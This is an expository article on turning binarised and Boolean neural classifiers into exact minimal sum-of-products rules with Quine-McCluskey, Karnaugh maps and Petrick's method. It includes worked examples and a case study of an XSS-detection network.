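# Extracting minimal sum-of-products rules from binarised neural classifiers

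## What a binarised classifier computes and what a rule for it looks like

In a binarised neural network, every neuron outputs one of only two values. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In most designs the weights also take only two values. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for training networks whose weights and activations (the neurons' outputs) are all +1 or −1 at run time. The attraction was speed and low power consumption, and on easy tasks the loss of accuracy was slight. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the paper's best binarised network misclassified 0.96% of the test images, against 0.94% for a conventional network.

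Binarising increases the error more in small networks. *FINN* (Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues, 2016), which describes a system for running binarised networks on reconfigurable chips, compared binarised and unbinarised networks of equal size on the same digits. With three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, binarising raised the error from 2.70% to 6.58%. With 4,096 neurons per layer, it raised the error from 0.91% to 1.17%.

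Two-valued signals also help explain the network. If the inputs are bits too and the network is a classifier with a yes-or-no output, it computes a Boolean function, which assigns a fixed value of true or false to every combination of true-or-false inputs. In principle, a person can write this function as a table and reduce it to a short list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then yes". A reader can go through those rules line by line, which nobody can usefully do with a matrix of weights.

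### The arithmetic of one neuron

In a binarised neuron with n inputs and n weights, every input and weight is +1 or −1. Multiplying an input by its weight gives +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. If the number of agreeing pairs is a, the weighted sum is a − (n − a), or 2a − n, so the count of agreements is enough to compute the sum. Umuroglu and colleagues used this to replace signed addition with a count of set bits, which roughly halved the circuitry for that step.

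Two more operations follow the sum. Batch normalisation, a device that makes training more stable, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale α and adds a shift γ. After training all four are constants. The sign function then outputs +1 if the result is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Writing s for the weighted sum and b for the neuron's bias (a constant added to the sum), the output is +1 exactly when

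α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

If α is positive, this rearranges to s ≥ μ − b − σγ/α. Since s is an integer, rounding the right-hand side up to an integer C doesn't change the result. Substituting 2a − n for s gives a ≥ (C + n)/2, and rounding this bound up gives an integer k. The neuron therefore tests only whether at least k inputs agree with their weights. If α is negative, the inequality is reversed, and flipping the sign of every weight restores its direction. If α is zero, the neuron's output never changes.

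*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) works through an example with two inputs. The weights are +1 and −1, the bias is −0.5, and the normalisation constants are α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The threshold on the sum is about −1.27, which rounds up to −1. This gives k = 1, so at least one of the two inputs must agree with its weight for the neuron to output +1. If +1 means true and −1 means false, the first input agrees when it is true and the second agrees when it is false. The neuron therefore computes "x1 or not x2", a rule that contains none of the decimal constants.

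A literal is an input variable or its negation, such as "x1" or "not x2". Every neuron with weights of +1 and −1 reduces to a k-of-n function, which is true when at least k of its n literals are true. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, write neurons directly in this form, for example "at least 2 of x1, not x2 and x3". A k-of-n function is the equal-weights case of a threshold function, a Boolean function that is true when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed threshold.

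### From neurons to a network

In a binarised network with one binary output, each layer computes bits from the bits it receives, so the output is a Boolean function of the input. Narodytska and colleagues gave the first exact encoding of a whole deep network as a single Boolean formula. A network that chooses among several classes compares scores in its last layer, but one can treat each class separately, with one Boolean function for "is this a 7?" and another for "is this an 8?".

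*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose weights can be any real number, not just +1 or −1. Their inputs are 0 or 1, and their step activations output 1 when the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Each neuron still takes in bits and outputs a bit, so the same argument applies.

Courbariaux and colleagues point out that the first layer of a binarised network usually receives ordinary numbers, such as the 8-bit brightness of a pixel, rather than binary values. They split each number into its eight bits and weight the bits by powers of two. The network then computes a Boolean function, but with eight times as many variables, and the first-layer neurons become threshold functions with unequal weights.

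### A neuron with three inputs

Shi and colleagues give a neuron small enough to write out in full. It has inputs A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 exactly when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Its truth table, the list of every input combination with the output for each, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
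| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The simplest way to turn the table into rules is to write one rule for each row with output 1. An AND of literals is a product, and a product that names every input is a minterm, so it is true on exactly one row. The neuron has four minterms:

- not A and B and not C
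- A and not B and not C
- A and B and not C
- A and B and C

Joining products with OR gives a sum of products (SoP), which logicians call disjunctive normal form (DNF). The canonical form is the SoP with one minterm for each true row of the truth table. It always exists and is always correct, but it only restates the table in another notation.

This neuron has a shorter SoP, (A and B) or (A and not C) or (B and not C). It has three products and six literals, where the canonical form has four products and twelve literals. It is shorter because it leaves out conditions that make no difference. For example, when A and B are both 1, the output is 1 whatever C is, so the last two minterms merge into "A and B". Three products is the fewest possible, because any product that is true on two of the rows 010, 100 and 111 is also true on a row where the output is 0. A minimal SoP for a function is one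 with the fewest products and, among those, the fewest literals. Finding one by eye works for three inputs but not for many more, so larger functions need a procedure.

The SoP again omits the decimal weights. The whole-number rule A + B − C ≥ 1 has the same truth table, as do infinitely many other choices of weights. "At least two of A, B and not C" describes the same function more briefly than any SoP can.

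Suppose the neuron screens loan applications, with A standing for a steady income, B for owning a home and C for a missed payment. The minimal SoP then gives three rules for approval: income and home, income and no missed payment, or home and no missed payment. Together, these rules are a global explanation because they describe the classifier's behaviour on all inputs. *TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) contrasts this with a local explanation, which gives a reason for a single decision.

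Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, define one exact kind of local explanation as a set of the applicant's feature values where every input sharing those values gets the same class, and dropping any value from the set breaks this guarantee. An applicant with an income, no home and no missed payment has one such explanation, "income and no missed payment". For an applicant with an income, a home and no missed payment, each of the three rules is a valid explanation. An applicant with no income, no home and no missed payment is turned down, and the explanation is "no income and no home", which is not in the list of rules because the list describes only approvals. A local explanation of this kind is true of the classifier but leaves most of it undescribed.

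### What people may want from an auditable rule

*Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features* (Mereani and Howe, 2019) argues that replacing a network with its Boolean function gives a rule system in which every decision is "explainable and auditable". "Auditable" can mean at least four things, and a rule list can be auditable in some of these senses but not others.

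One requirement is that the rules match the network exactly, giving its output on every possible input, whereas approximate rules match it only on some. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) splits this into two conditions. Rules should be correct, so that whatever they predict is what the network outputs, and they should cover the network's behaviour, so that no input is left undecided. In the loan example, without the rule "home and no missed payment" the two remaining rules are still correct, but they miss the applicant whose only assets are a home and a clean record. Adding "income" as a rule by itself would make the list incorrect, because it would approve someone with an income, no home and a missed payment, whom the network turns down. Exact rules also reproduce the network's mistakes, such as turning down the wrong people.

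Checking that a list of rules matches a network with three inputs takes eight lines of arithmetic, one for each row of the truth table. Mereani and Howe's network, which detects cross-site scripting (attacks that slip malicious code into web pages), has 34 Boolean features and so about 17 billion rows to check. Wurm proves that deciding whether given rules hold for a Boolean network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a false rule quickly, but nobody knows a method that confirms every true rule quickly. A list of rules could therefore match a network perfectly without anyone being able to confirm it.

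A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solved for particular networks. Yang and colleagues built a solver for binarised networks that backs each verdict with a proof that a separate program can verify. It gave verified proofs for 99% of the benchmark questions in which no counterexample exists. Those questions were about whether small changes to an input could alter its class. Checking a rule is logically similar, since it means finding out whether any input meets the rule's conditions but gets the other output. The proofs also exposed a bug in the solver during development.

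A rule list may also have to be short enough to read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict standard under which a person can use the model to work through every step from the input to the prediction in reasonable time. Rules do not automatically meet this standard, and Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Soegeng and colleagues, whose method produces exact global rules, also warn that such rules do not guarantee human understanding.

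To understand a rule, a reader must also know what its literals mean. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, report from their experience of building systems for real users that models are only as interpretable as their features. Even a simple regression can be impossible to follow if its inputs are obscure. Many of Mereani and Howe's literals are easy to interpret, since a security analyst knows what it means for a script to contain "alert" or "iframe". The third bit of a pixel's brightness is hard to interpret, and so is the output of a hidden neuron. A rule for the last layer in terms of the layer before it can be exact, short and easy to check, and still be meaningless to the reader until someone explains each of those hidden outputs.

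Researchers differ over how many of these demands a method can meet at once and which to relax. When there are few features, Mereani and Howe tabulate the entire network and minimise the table by the Quine-McCluskey method, a standard procedure for finding a minimal SoP. The main drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the table doubles in size with every added input, so exact minimisation soon becomes infeasible. Soegeng and colleagues avoid the large table by training models whose nodes each read only a few inputs, which keeps each node's table small enough to minimise. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, accept approximation. They convert a trained language model into logic block by block, and in the widest tables they fit only the rows that occur in their data. They treat the other rows as don't-cares,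 to which the minimiser may assign either output. Shi and colleagues keep exactness but give up the rule list, compiling the network into decision diagrams, which are graphs that test the inputs in a fixed order and share repeated parts.

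## How Quine-McCluskey finds the shortest sum of products

The Quine-McCluskey method takes a truth table and returns a minimal sum of products. Its first stage finds every prime implicant of the function. A prime implicant is a product that guarantees a true output, but no longer does so if any one of its literals is removed. The second stage picks the fewest prime implicants that together cover every row where the output is true.

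*The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions* (Quine, 1952) set out both stages. Quine was a logician, but the problem also mattered to engineers, because Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 that such formulas correspond to electric circuits. Shortening a formula therefore simplified the circuit. *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (McCluskey, 1956) turned the procedure into a routine that a computer could run. McCluskey wanted to reduce the number of relays and diodes in a circuit, and the same routine applied to a neural network reduces the number of rules a person has to read.

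The example is a small network with three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron, h1, outputs 1 when a + b + c ≥ 1, meaning at least one input is 1. The second, h2, outputs 1 when a + b + c ≥ 3, meaning all three inputs are 1. The output neuron is true when h1 − h2 ≥ 1, which happens when the inputs are not all equal.

| a | b | c | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
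| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Six rows are true, so the canonical form has six minterms and eighteen literals.

### Merging rows on a map

Quine-McCluskey shortens a sum of products using one law of Boolean algebra: (x and y) or (x and not y) equals x. Rows 100 and 101 of the table are both true and differ only in c, so their two minterms merge into "a and not b".

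Karnaugh (1953), in *The Map Method for Synthesis of Combinational Logic Circuits*, rearranged the truth table so that a person can see which rows merge. The map of the example network looks like this:

| | bc = 00 | bc = 01 | bc = 11 | bc = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns run 00, 01, 11, 10 instead of in counting order, so any two neighbouring squares differ in exactly one input. The leftmost and rightmost columns also differ in one input, so Karnaugh treats them as neighbours, as though the map were a cylinder. Two neighbouring 1s merge into a product with one fewer literal. Merging a rectangle of four 1s removes two literals and merging a rectangle of eight removes three, so larger rectangles give shorter rules.

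This map has no rectangle of four 1s. Its 1s form a closed ring: from 001 right to 011 and 010, down to 110, round the back of the cylinder to 100, right to 101 and up to 001 again. The only possible merges are the six pairs of neighbours on the ring. Three pairs are enough to cover all six squares if one takes every other pair, and there are two ways to do so:

- (a and not b) or (b and not c) or (c and not a)
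- (b and not a) or (c and not b) or (a and not c)

Karnaugh also had a quick way to prove that an answer is as short as possible. He marked some of the 1s with asterisks, chosen so that no block of 1s contains two asterisks. Each asterisk then needs its own product. Here 001, 010 and 100 can all be marked, so every SoP for this network has at least three products. The test can't always prove that an answer is minimal, because some functions need more products than the number of asterisks that can be placed.

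A flat Karnaugh map works for up to four inputs. For six, Karnaugh suggested a cube made of four stacked plexiglass sheets, with coloured roulette chips as markers, and for nine, eight such cubes. Beyond that he expected the "mental gymnastics" to be formidable. Samuel Caldwell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a comment printed with the paper, thought even the six-input cube made groupings harder to see than the flat map. Most people can find the groupings by eye for up to about five or six inputs.

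### Finding the prime implicants by table

McCluskey's procedure represents each product as a string, so that products can be merged with a fixed rule, without anyone having to spot patterns. The string has one position per input, which holds 1 if the input must be on, 0 if it must be off, and a dash if it doesn't matter. With inputs a, b and c, "a and not b" becomes 10-. Two strings merge if their dashes are in the same positions and they differ in exactly one other position, which then becomes a dash.

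The procedure first groups the true rows by their number of 1s. In the example, 001, 010 and 100 have one 1, and 011, 101 and 110 have two. Strings that differ in a single position have counts of 1s that differ by one, so the procedure only has to compare each string with those in the next group. This takes nine comparisons in the example instead of the fifteen needed to compare every pair, and six of the nine find strings that differ in a single position.

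| Rows merged | Result | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 101 | 10- | a and not b |
| 010 and 110 | -10 | b and not c |
| 001 and 011 | 0-1 | c and not a |
| 010 and 011 | 01- | b and not a |
| 001 and 101 | -01 | c and not b |
| 100 and 110 | 1-0 | a and not c |

A string can merge more than once, and each of the six rows merges twice. Every string that merges gets a check mark. Each later round applies the same test to the new strings from the round before, until no merges remain. The strings without a check mark at the end are the prime implicants. Here the second round produces no merges, because all six new strings contain exactly one 1 and there is no next group to compare them with. The network therefore has six prime implicants of two literals each.

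Larger tables take more rounds of merging. One of McCluskey's examples has five inputs and sixteen true rows, and it takes three rounds. A single product, 0---0, covers eight of the rows, and the procedure ends with eight prime implicants.

Quine proved that a minimal SoP contains only prime implicants. If it contained any other product, one could remove a literal from that product and it would still guarantee a true output. The shortened SoP would have the same truth table and one literal fewer, so the original would not be minimal. The second stage therefore needs to consider only prime implicants.

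Quine (1955), in *A Way to Simplify Truth Functions*, also finds the prime implicants without the truth table. The method starts from any SoP and repeats two operations until neither applies. The first removes obvious redundancy, such as a product that contains all the literals of another. The second takes two products in which a variable appears with opposite signs, removes that variable and joins the remaining literals into a new product, provided the result doesn't contradict itself. From "a and not b" and "b and not c" it produces "a and not c". Starting from the first of the two three-product answers above, three uses of the second operation yield the other three prime implicants.

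Quine credited this result to Edward Samson and Burton Mills, who had written it up for the US Air Force in 1954. Archie Blake had already studied the SoP made up of all the prime implicants in a 1937 dissertation, and Blake (1938), in *Corrections to Canonical expressions in Boolean algebra*, describes adding terms obtained by eliminating a letter from pairs of terms. The shortcut starts from an existing SoP, but a trained network comes as a set of weights, and the direct way to get a first SoP from it is to fill in the truth table.

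### Choosing from the chart

The second stage uses a covering chart with a row for each prime implicant and a column for each minterm. A cross shows that the prime implicant is true on that minterm. The task is to choose the fewest rows that together have at least one cross in every column. In the chart for the example network, the columns follow the order of the ring on the map.

| Prime implicant | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 100 | 101 |
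|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: a and not b | | | | | × | × |
| Q: b and not c | | | × | × | | |
| R: c and not a | × | × | | | | |
| S: b and not a | | × | × | | | |
| T: c and not b | × | | | | | × |
| U: a and not c | | | | × | × | |

Many charts are easier than this one because some columns have a single cross. The prime implicant marked in such a column is essential, since no other covers that minterm, and every minimal SoP must include it. For example, the loan-screening neuron with the rule "at least two of A, B and not C" has four true rows and three prime implicants. Only "B and not C" covers 010, only "A and not C" covers 100, and only "A and B" covers 111, so all three are essential and together they form the minimal SoP. In McCluskey's five-input example, seven of the eight prime implicants are essential and already cover every minterm, so the eighth is dropped. This reduces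 the SoP from sixteen products with eighty literals to seven products with twenty-five.

If the essential prime implicants leave some columns uncovered, two kinds of deletion can simplify the remaining table. A prime implicant can be deleted if another one covers all the same remaining columns and has no more literals. A column can be deleted if every prime implicant that covers some other remaining column also covers this one. These deletions often leave a column with a single cross, so the prime implicant with that cross must be selected, and the process repeats. Dubrova's *Advanced Logic Design* calls the table left when no more reductions are possible the cyclic core.

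The chart for the example network is a cyclic core from the start. Every column has two crosses, so no prime implicant is essential, and neither kind of deletion applies.

Starting with a correct list of rules and trimming it without the chart may not produce the shortest list. Quine showed this with this same function, written as (a and not b) or (b and not a) or (b and not c) or (c and not b). Removing any product or literal from this SoP changes the function, so trimming stops at four products even though three are enough.

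### Solving the cyclic core

One way to solve the core is by algebra. Stanley Petrick described the technique in a technical report in 1956, and McCluskey published the same idea that year. Let the letter P now stand for the statement "P is in the list", and likewise for the others. Column 100 has crosses in rows P and U, so the list must contain P or U. Each column gives a condition of this kind, and all six must hold:

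(P or U) and (P or T) and (R or T) and (R or S) and (Q or S) and (Q or U)

The first two conditions hold if P is in the list, or failing that if both T and U are, so together they reduce to "P or TU". The middle two reduce to "R or ST" and the last two to "Q or SU". Multiplying out these three brackets gives eight terms. Three of them contain the whole of STU plus something extra, so they are superfluous, which leaves

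PQR or STU or PQST or PRSU or QRTU.

Each term is a complete list of rules, none of which can be removed. PQR and STU are the two solutions found from the map. PQST is the four-product list at which trimming stops, even though shorter lists exist, and the remaining two terms are versions of it with the inputs relabelled.

Petrick's method finds every such list, so a person can choose among them by a measure other than the number of products. McCluskey used the full set to find the circuit with the fewest diodes, and an auditor might prefer the list whose literals are easiest to interpret. However, the multiplication can become very long. One of McCluskey's charts has only ten columns but gives twelve lists, two of which have the minimum of five products.

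Branch and bound avoids writing out all the lists. It picks a column with few crosses, tries one of the prime implicants that cover it, and simplifies the chart before choosing again. In the example, suppose the search starts with P, which covers columns 100 and 101. The only remaining column T covers is 001, which R also covers, and the only one U covers is 110, which Q also covers. T and U can therefore be removed, which leaves R as the only choice for 001 and Q as the only choice for 110, so the search finds PQR.

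The search uses a lower bound on the number of products needed to decide when to stop. The chart has six columns and no prime implicant covers more than two, so any solution needs at least three prime implicants. PQR has three, so it is minimal, and the search can skip the branch that starts with U. In general, the search abandons a branch as soon as the number of products already chosen, plus a lower bound on the number still needed, is at least the size of the best solution so far.

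Such a simple bound is sometimes too low to prove that a selection is minimal. In McCluskey's example with five inputs and twenty-six true rows, a quick selection found nine products and swapping reduced these to eight, but the bound was seven. Eight was the minimum, although the swapping procedure could not prove it. Choosing the fewest products is NP-hard, and people usually use heuristic programs such as Espresso for large cases. *ECE 595Z* (2012), a university course on digital design, describes Espresso as aiming for near-optimal results without a guarantee.

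### Two correct answers with no rule in common

The example network has two minimal SoPs. Swapping a and b turns one into the other, and so does negating all three inputs. McCluskey used symmetries like these to derive one minimal SoP from another without a second search.

The two lists can also give different reasons for the same decision. On the input 100, the only rule that applies in the first list is "a and not b", and the only one in the second is "a and not c". Each is a valid local explanation of the decision. Two teams could minimise the same network correctly, publish equally short lists and give different reasons for every approval. A reader would need the truth table or some algebra to see that both lists describe the same classifier. A minimal SoP therefore shows exactly when the network approves an input, but the choice of these three rules over the other three may depend only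 on the order in which the program tried them.

### How don't-cares shorten the rules

Karnaugh treats a row as a don't-care if its input combination never occurs in practice, or if it occurs but the output then has no effect. The example network contains a case of the first kind. Its output neuron never receives h1 = 0 with h2 = 1, because h1 = 0 means that no inputs are on and h2 = 1 means that three are.

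McCluskey chooses the outputs that give the shortest SoP by including the don't-care rows in the first stage and leaving them out of the second. Don't-care rows can merge with true rows to produce prime implicants with fewer literals. But they get no column in the covering chart, so no product is added to the list just to cover them.

Treating every don't-care as true can produce an SoP with more products than necessary. McCluskey's four-input example has true rows 0101, 0110 and 1101, and don't-cares 1001 and 1110. The prime implicants are -101, -110 and 1-01. The first two cover all three true rows, so the minimal SoP has two products. It makes 1110 true and 1001 false. If both had to be true, the SoP would need a third product, 1-01, to cover 1001.

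In the not-all-equal network, suppose row 111 is a don't-care. It merges with 011, 101 and 110, and the next round of merging produces --1, -1- and 1--. The minimal SoP is now "a or b or c", with three literals instead of six. If 000 is also a don't-care, all eight rows merge into one string of dashes and the rule becomes "always yes". Neither rule matches the network on all inputs. If 111 occurs, "a or b or c" gives yes where the network gives no, so an auditor needs to know which rows the minimiser treated as don't-cares and why.

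### When the rules for "no" are shorter

A SoP lists the conditions for a yes. Minimising the negated function instead gives the conditions for a no, and this list can be shorter. The example network is false on 000 and 111. These rows cannot merge because they differ in three positions, so the negated function has a minimal SoP of two products, "a and b and c" and "not a and not b and not c". A reader then has two rules to remember instead of three, and the answer is yes in all other cases.

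Negating this SoP gives a formula for the original function. By De Morgan's laws, negation exchanges AND with OR and flips every literal, so the result is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c).

This is a product of sums, an AND of clauses that are each an OR of literals. Here it also follows the structure of the network, since the first clause is h1 and the second is "not h2". Karnaugh read such formulas off the map by grouping the 0s instead of the 1s. Neither form is always shorter. In one of his examples, the SoP "B or (A and C)" is shorter than the equivalent product of sums, "(A or B) and (B or C)".

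The gap widens with more inputs. A not-all-equal network with n inputs still has two rules for no, "all on" and "all off", but it needs at least n rules for yes. Each row with a single 1 needs its own product, because a product true on two such rows could contain only negated inputs and would also be true on the all-zero row, where the answer is no.

Other functions have a far larger gap. Take m clauses with two variables each:

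(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and ... and (x2m−1 or x2m)

Suppose a function is true when at least one variable is on in each of m separate pairs. It can be written as m clauses joined by AND, where each clause is the OR of one pair. Multiplying this out means choosing one variable from every clause, which can be done in 2^m ways, so the SoP has 2^m products of m literals each. Minimisation can't shorten this SoP. Quine notes that if no variable in a SoP appears both with and without a negation, the SoP is minimal once any product that contains another is removed. Here no variable is negated and no product contains another. With m = 10, there are twenty inputs and 1,024 rules for yes, while the negated function needs only ten rules, one for each pair, which applies when both variables in the pair are off.

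Trying both forms and keeping the shorter one is an easy precaution, but both can be long. One example joins the formula above by OR to the reverse pattern on fresh variables, (y1 and y2) or (y3 and y4) and so on, again with m pairs. The SoP for yes has 2^m + m products. The SoP for no has m × 2^m, because it must combine each of the m ways to make the first part false with each of the 2^m ways to make the second part false. Both are minimal by Quine's criterion. With ten pairs in each part, the network has forty inputs and needs 1,034 rules for yes or 10,240 for no, although the combined formula has only forty literals.

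## The case for minimising a whole network's truth table

Quine-McCluskey needs only a truth table, which one can build by running the network on every combination of inputs and recording each yes or no. With n Boolean inputs, the table has 2^n rows. Minimising it gives rules that agree with the network on every possible input. The procedure uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works whatever the number of layers, the weights or the activation functions. The hidden neurons don't have to be binary, as long as the inputs and the final answer are.

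When the number of inputs, n, is small, minimising the full truth table is one of the best ways to find out what a network does. The table covers every possible input, whereas testing on a sample leaves some unchecked. Building it takes 1,024 runs for ten inputs and about a million for twenty, which is little work for a computer. If the extracted rules then replace the network, as Mereani and Howe propose, the explanation cannot differ from the system it explains, because the system uses those same rules.

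A rule list also makes some questions easy to answer. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the loan-screening neuron ever approves someone with a missed payment. The auditor only needs to look for a product that doesn't require a clean record. "Income and home" is one, so the answer is yes. If every product required a clean record, the answer would be no. This check takes one pass through the list, whereas answering the same question from the weights of an arbitrary network is the kind of problem that Wurm proved co-NP-complete.

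### Treating the network as a black box

Researchers were extracting rules from networks long before binarised networks became popular. Kamruzzaman and Hasan (2005) review the early methods in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks*. Saito and Nakano, working on medical diagnosis in 1988, treated their network as a black box, changing its inputs and observing the effect on its output.

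Other methods extract rules from a network's weights and activations. Towell and Shavlik searched each neuron for sets of connections whose weights add up to more than the neuron's bias. Setiono's NeuroRule starts with a network that has one hidden layer and has been pruned of unimportant connections. It groups the hidden neurons' activations into a few levels, then derives one set of rules from the inputs to those levels and another from the levels to the output. Merging the two sets gives a sum of products. Such methods depend on the network's architecture, and pruning can change the behaviour that the rules should explain.

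The idea of extracting binary rules from any type of network goes back to Ismail Taha and Joydeep Ghosh, whose *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks* (1999) presents three techniques. Two of them work only on networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. The third, BIO-RE (Binarized Input-Output Rule Extraction), works on any network because it uses only the inputs and outputs. Taha and Ghosh wanted it for hybrid systems, in which experts' knowledge shapes the initial network and training then adjusts it. The rules extracted after training could be used to justify the system's decisions and to correct the experts' original knowledge.

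The techniques were tested on two standard data sets, one of iris flowers and one of breast tumours. The tumour data has nine numeric measurements per case, so a binary method must first convert each measurement into bits. One bit per measurement would give a table of only 512 rows, but the rules would then give the same answer for any two tumours that fall on the same side of every cut-off, however much their measurements differ.

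In later work, Yedjour, Benyettou and Yedjour (2011) combined Quine-McCluskey with genetic algorithms, which search by random variation and selection. *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks using genetic algorithms* cites their work.

Mereani and Howe mention a standard objection that black-box methods are less likely to find all the correct rules than methods that analyse the weights. The objection is fair for methods that query the network on some inputs and guess at the rest, but it doesn't apply to a complete truth table, which contains the network's output for every input.

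### A direct test on malicious scripts

Mereani and Howe's own experiment is the most direct test of the idea. Their networks detect cross-site scripting. In the stored form of this attack, which Mereani and Howe had studied earlier, an attacker plants a script in user content such as a blog comment, forum post or profile. The site saves the script in its database, and the browser of every later visitor to the page runs it.

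The data consists of 43,218 files, 28,068 of them benign and 15,150 malicious. Mereani and Howe trained on 19,122 files and tested on the other 24,096, of which 10,000 were malicious. Nearly a third of the benign files are plain text, which probably makes the task easier than it sounds.

Each feature records whether a particular word or character occurs in the file. The researchers started with 62 features and kept 34, using a selection procedure that adds the most useful feature first. The top four are the word "alert" (a JavaScript command that opens a message box), the character "<", an opening curly bracket and a question mark. The networks had one hidden layer of ten neurons. They were not binarised, but the features and the verdict were Boolean, which is all the method requires.

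One network used only the 16 highest-ranked features, so its truth table had 65,536 rows, and Mereani and Howe filled in all of them. The network classed 41,549 rows as malicious and 23,987 as benign, and minimisation reduced the benign rows to 2,560 products. Any file that matches none of these products is classed as malicious. Because the rules reproduce the network exactly, their test accuracy is also 99.78%. They miss 6 of the 10,000 attacks and misclassify 47 of the 14,096 benign files as malicious.

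The method fully met its own aims here. It converted a conventional network into an exact list of rules without analysing the network's weights, and the list is more than nine times shorter than the canonical form.

The list is still long, and its rules are probably long too. Mereani and Howe count the rules but not their literals, though the ninefold reduction allows a rough estimate. A product that leaves out three of the sixteen features covers eight rows, and one that leaves out four covers sixteen. If the products overlapped little, a typical rule would therefore still name twelve or thirteen features. Heavy overlap would allow shorter rules.

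The figure of 2,560 may not be the minimum. Mereani and Howe used a free program, Logic Friday, which they say applies the tabular method, another name for Quine-McCluskey. But Rickman, announcing the program in *free windows software for boolean logic analysis*, said that it minimises with Espresso, which is heuristic. The rules would be correct either way, but a somewhat shorter list might exist.

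### Approximating the larger network

The better network used all 34 features and reached 99.88% accuracy. Mereani and Howe judged its truth table of 17 billion rows infeasible to produce and reduce. Producing the table may be easier than reducing it. One run of a network this small takes about 350 multiplications, so the whole table needs about six trillion, which a current graphics processor could finish in minutes. The minimiser would then have to find and merge products among billions of rows.

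Mereani and Howe instead built smaller tables that approximate the network. The four-feature version has sixteen rows, one for each combination of "alert", "<", the curly bracket and the question mark. To label the row in which the first two are present and the others absent, for example, the method takes 1,024 cases from the training set and sets those four features to the row's values, leaving the other 30 unchanged. It then runs the network on all 1,024 altered cases and labels the row with the more common output.

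The training cases keep the other features realistic. During development, the researchers found that filling in those features at random didn't work well. Random combinations rarely resemble real scripts, and a default verdict dominated the results.

They repeated the procedure with more and more features.

| Features in the table | Benign rows | Rules after minimising | Test accuracy | Time (seconds) |
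|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 98.95% | 120 |
| 8 | 156 | 29 | 98.13% | 390 |
| 10 | 640 | 62 | 99.15% | 7,846 |
| 12 | 2,536 | 229 | 99.82% | 30,598 |
| 16 | 25,744 | 2,488 | 99.90% | 482,618 |

Even a table with one feature does fairly well. Its single rule, "no alert means benign", is right for 91.96% of the test files. It catches 8,070 of the 10,000 attacks and wrongly blocks only 6 benign files. Because the rule is so short, anyone can see that an attacker only has to avoid the word "alert" to get past it, as 1,930 of the test attacks do.

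Adding features doesn't always improve accuracy. The table with eight features makes 450 errors, compared with 253 for the table with four, and Mereani and Howe attribute the increase to the seventh feature, which records web addresses. Going from ten features to twelve removes 162 errors and adds 167 rules, but going from twelve to sixteen removes only 17 errors and adds 2,259 rules. For someone who has to read the list, the version with 229 rules looks like a much better choice than the headline result.

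The largest table took more than five and a half days to build, mostly because of the sampling. Each of its 65,536 rows needs 1,024 runs of the network, which makes about 67 million runs in all. The exact table for the 16-feature network needs one run per row, which would take less than eight minutes at the same pace.

The sampled rules make 24 errors on the 24,096 test files but only approximate their network. The exact rules make 53 errors, match their network on every input and are much faster to produce. An auditor who needs exactness could reasonably accept the 29 extra errors and ask for a network with fewer inputs.

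Sampling can be faster. Mereani and Howe (2021), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Other Classifiers Applied to XSS Detection*, start with 32 training cases per row. If fewer than 25 of them get the same classification, the method uses 64 cases, and if fewer than 50 of those agree, it uses 128. This cut the time for sixteen features to 10,645 seconds, about three hours, and produced 2,766 rules with 99.87% accuracy.

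The smaller samples made some of the shorter lists much worse. With eight features, the new rules wrongly blocked 777 benign files, compared with 12 for the old rules. With one feature, they classified every file as benign, including all 10,000 attacks. The network type and features were the same, so the rules depend noticeably on how the researchers sampled the network.

### Accuracy is not agreement with the network

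The sampled rules with sixteen features are 99.90% accurate and the network they approximate is 99.88% accurate, a difference of three files. Mereani and Howe take this as evidence that the extraction succeeded. The rule list is indeed as good a detector as the network. But accuracy measures how often the rules match the correct labels, and someone using them to audit the network needs to know how often they match the network's output.

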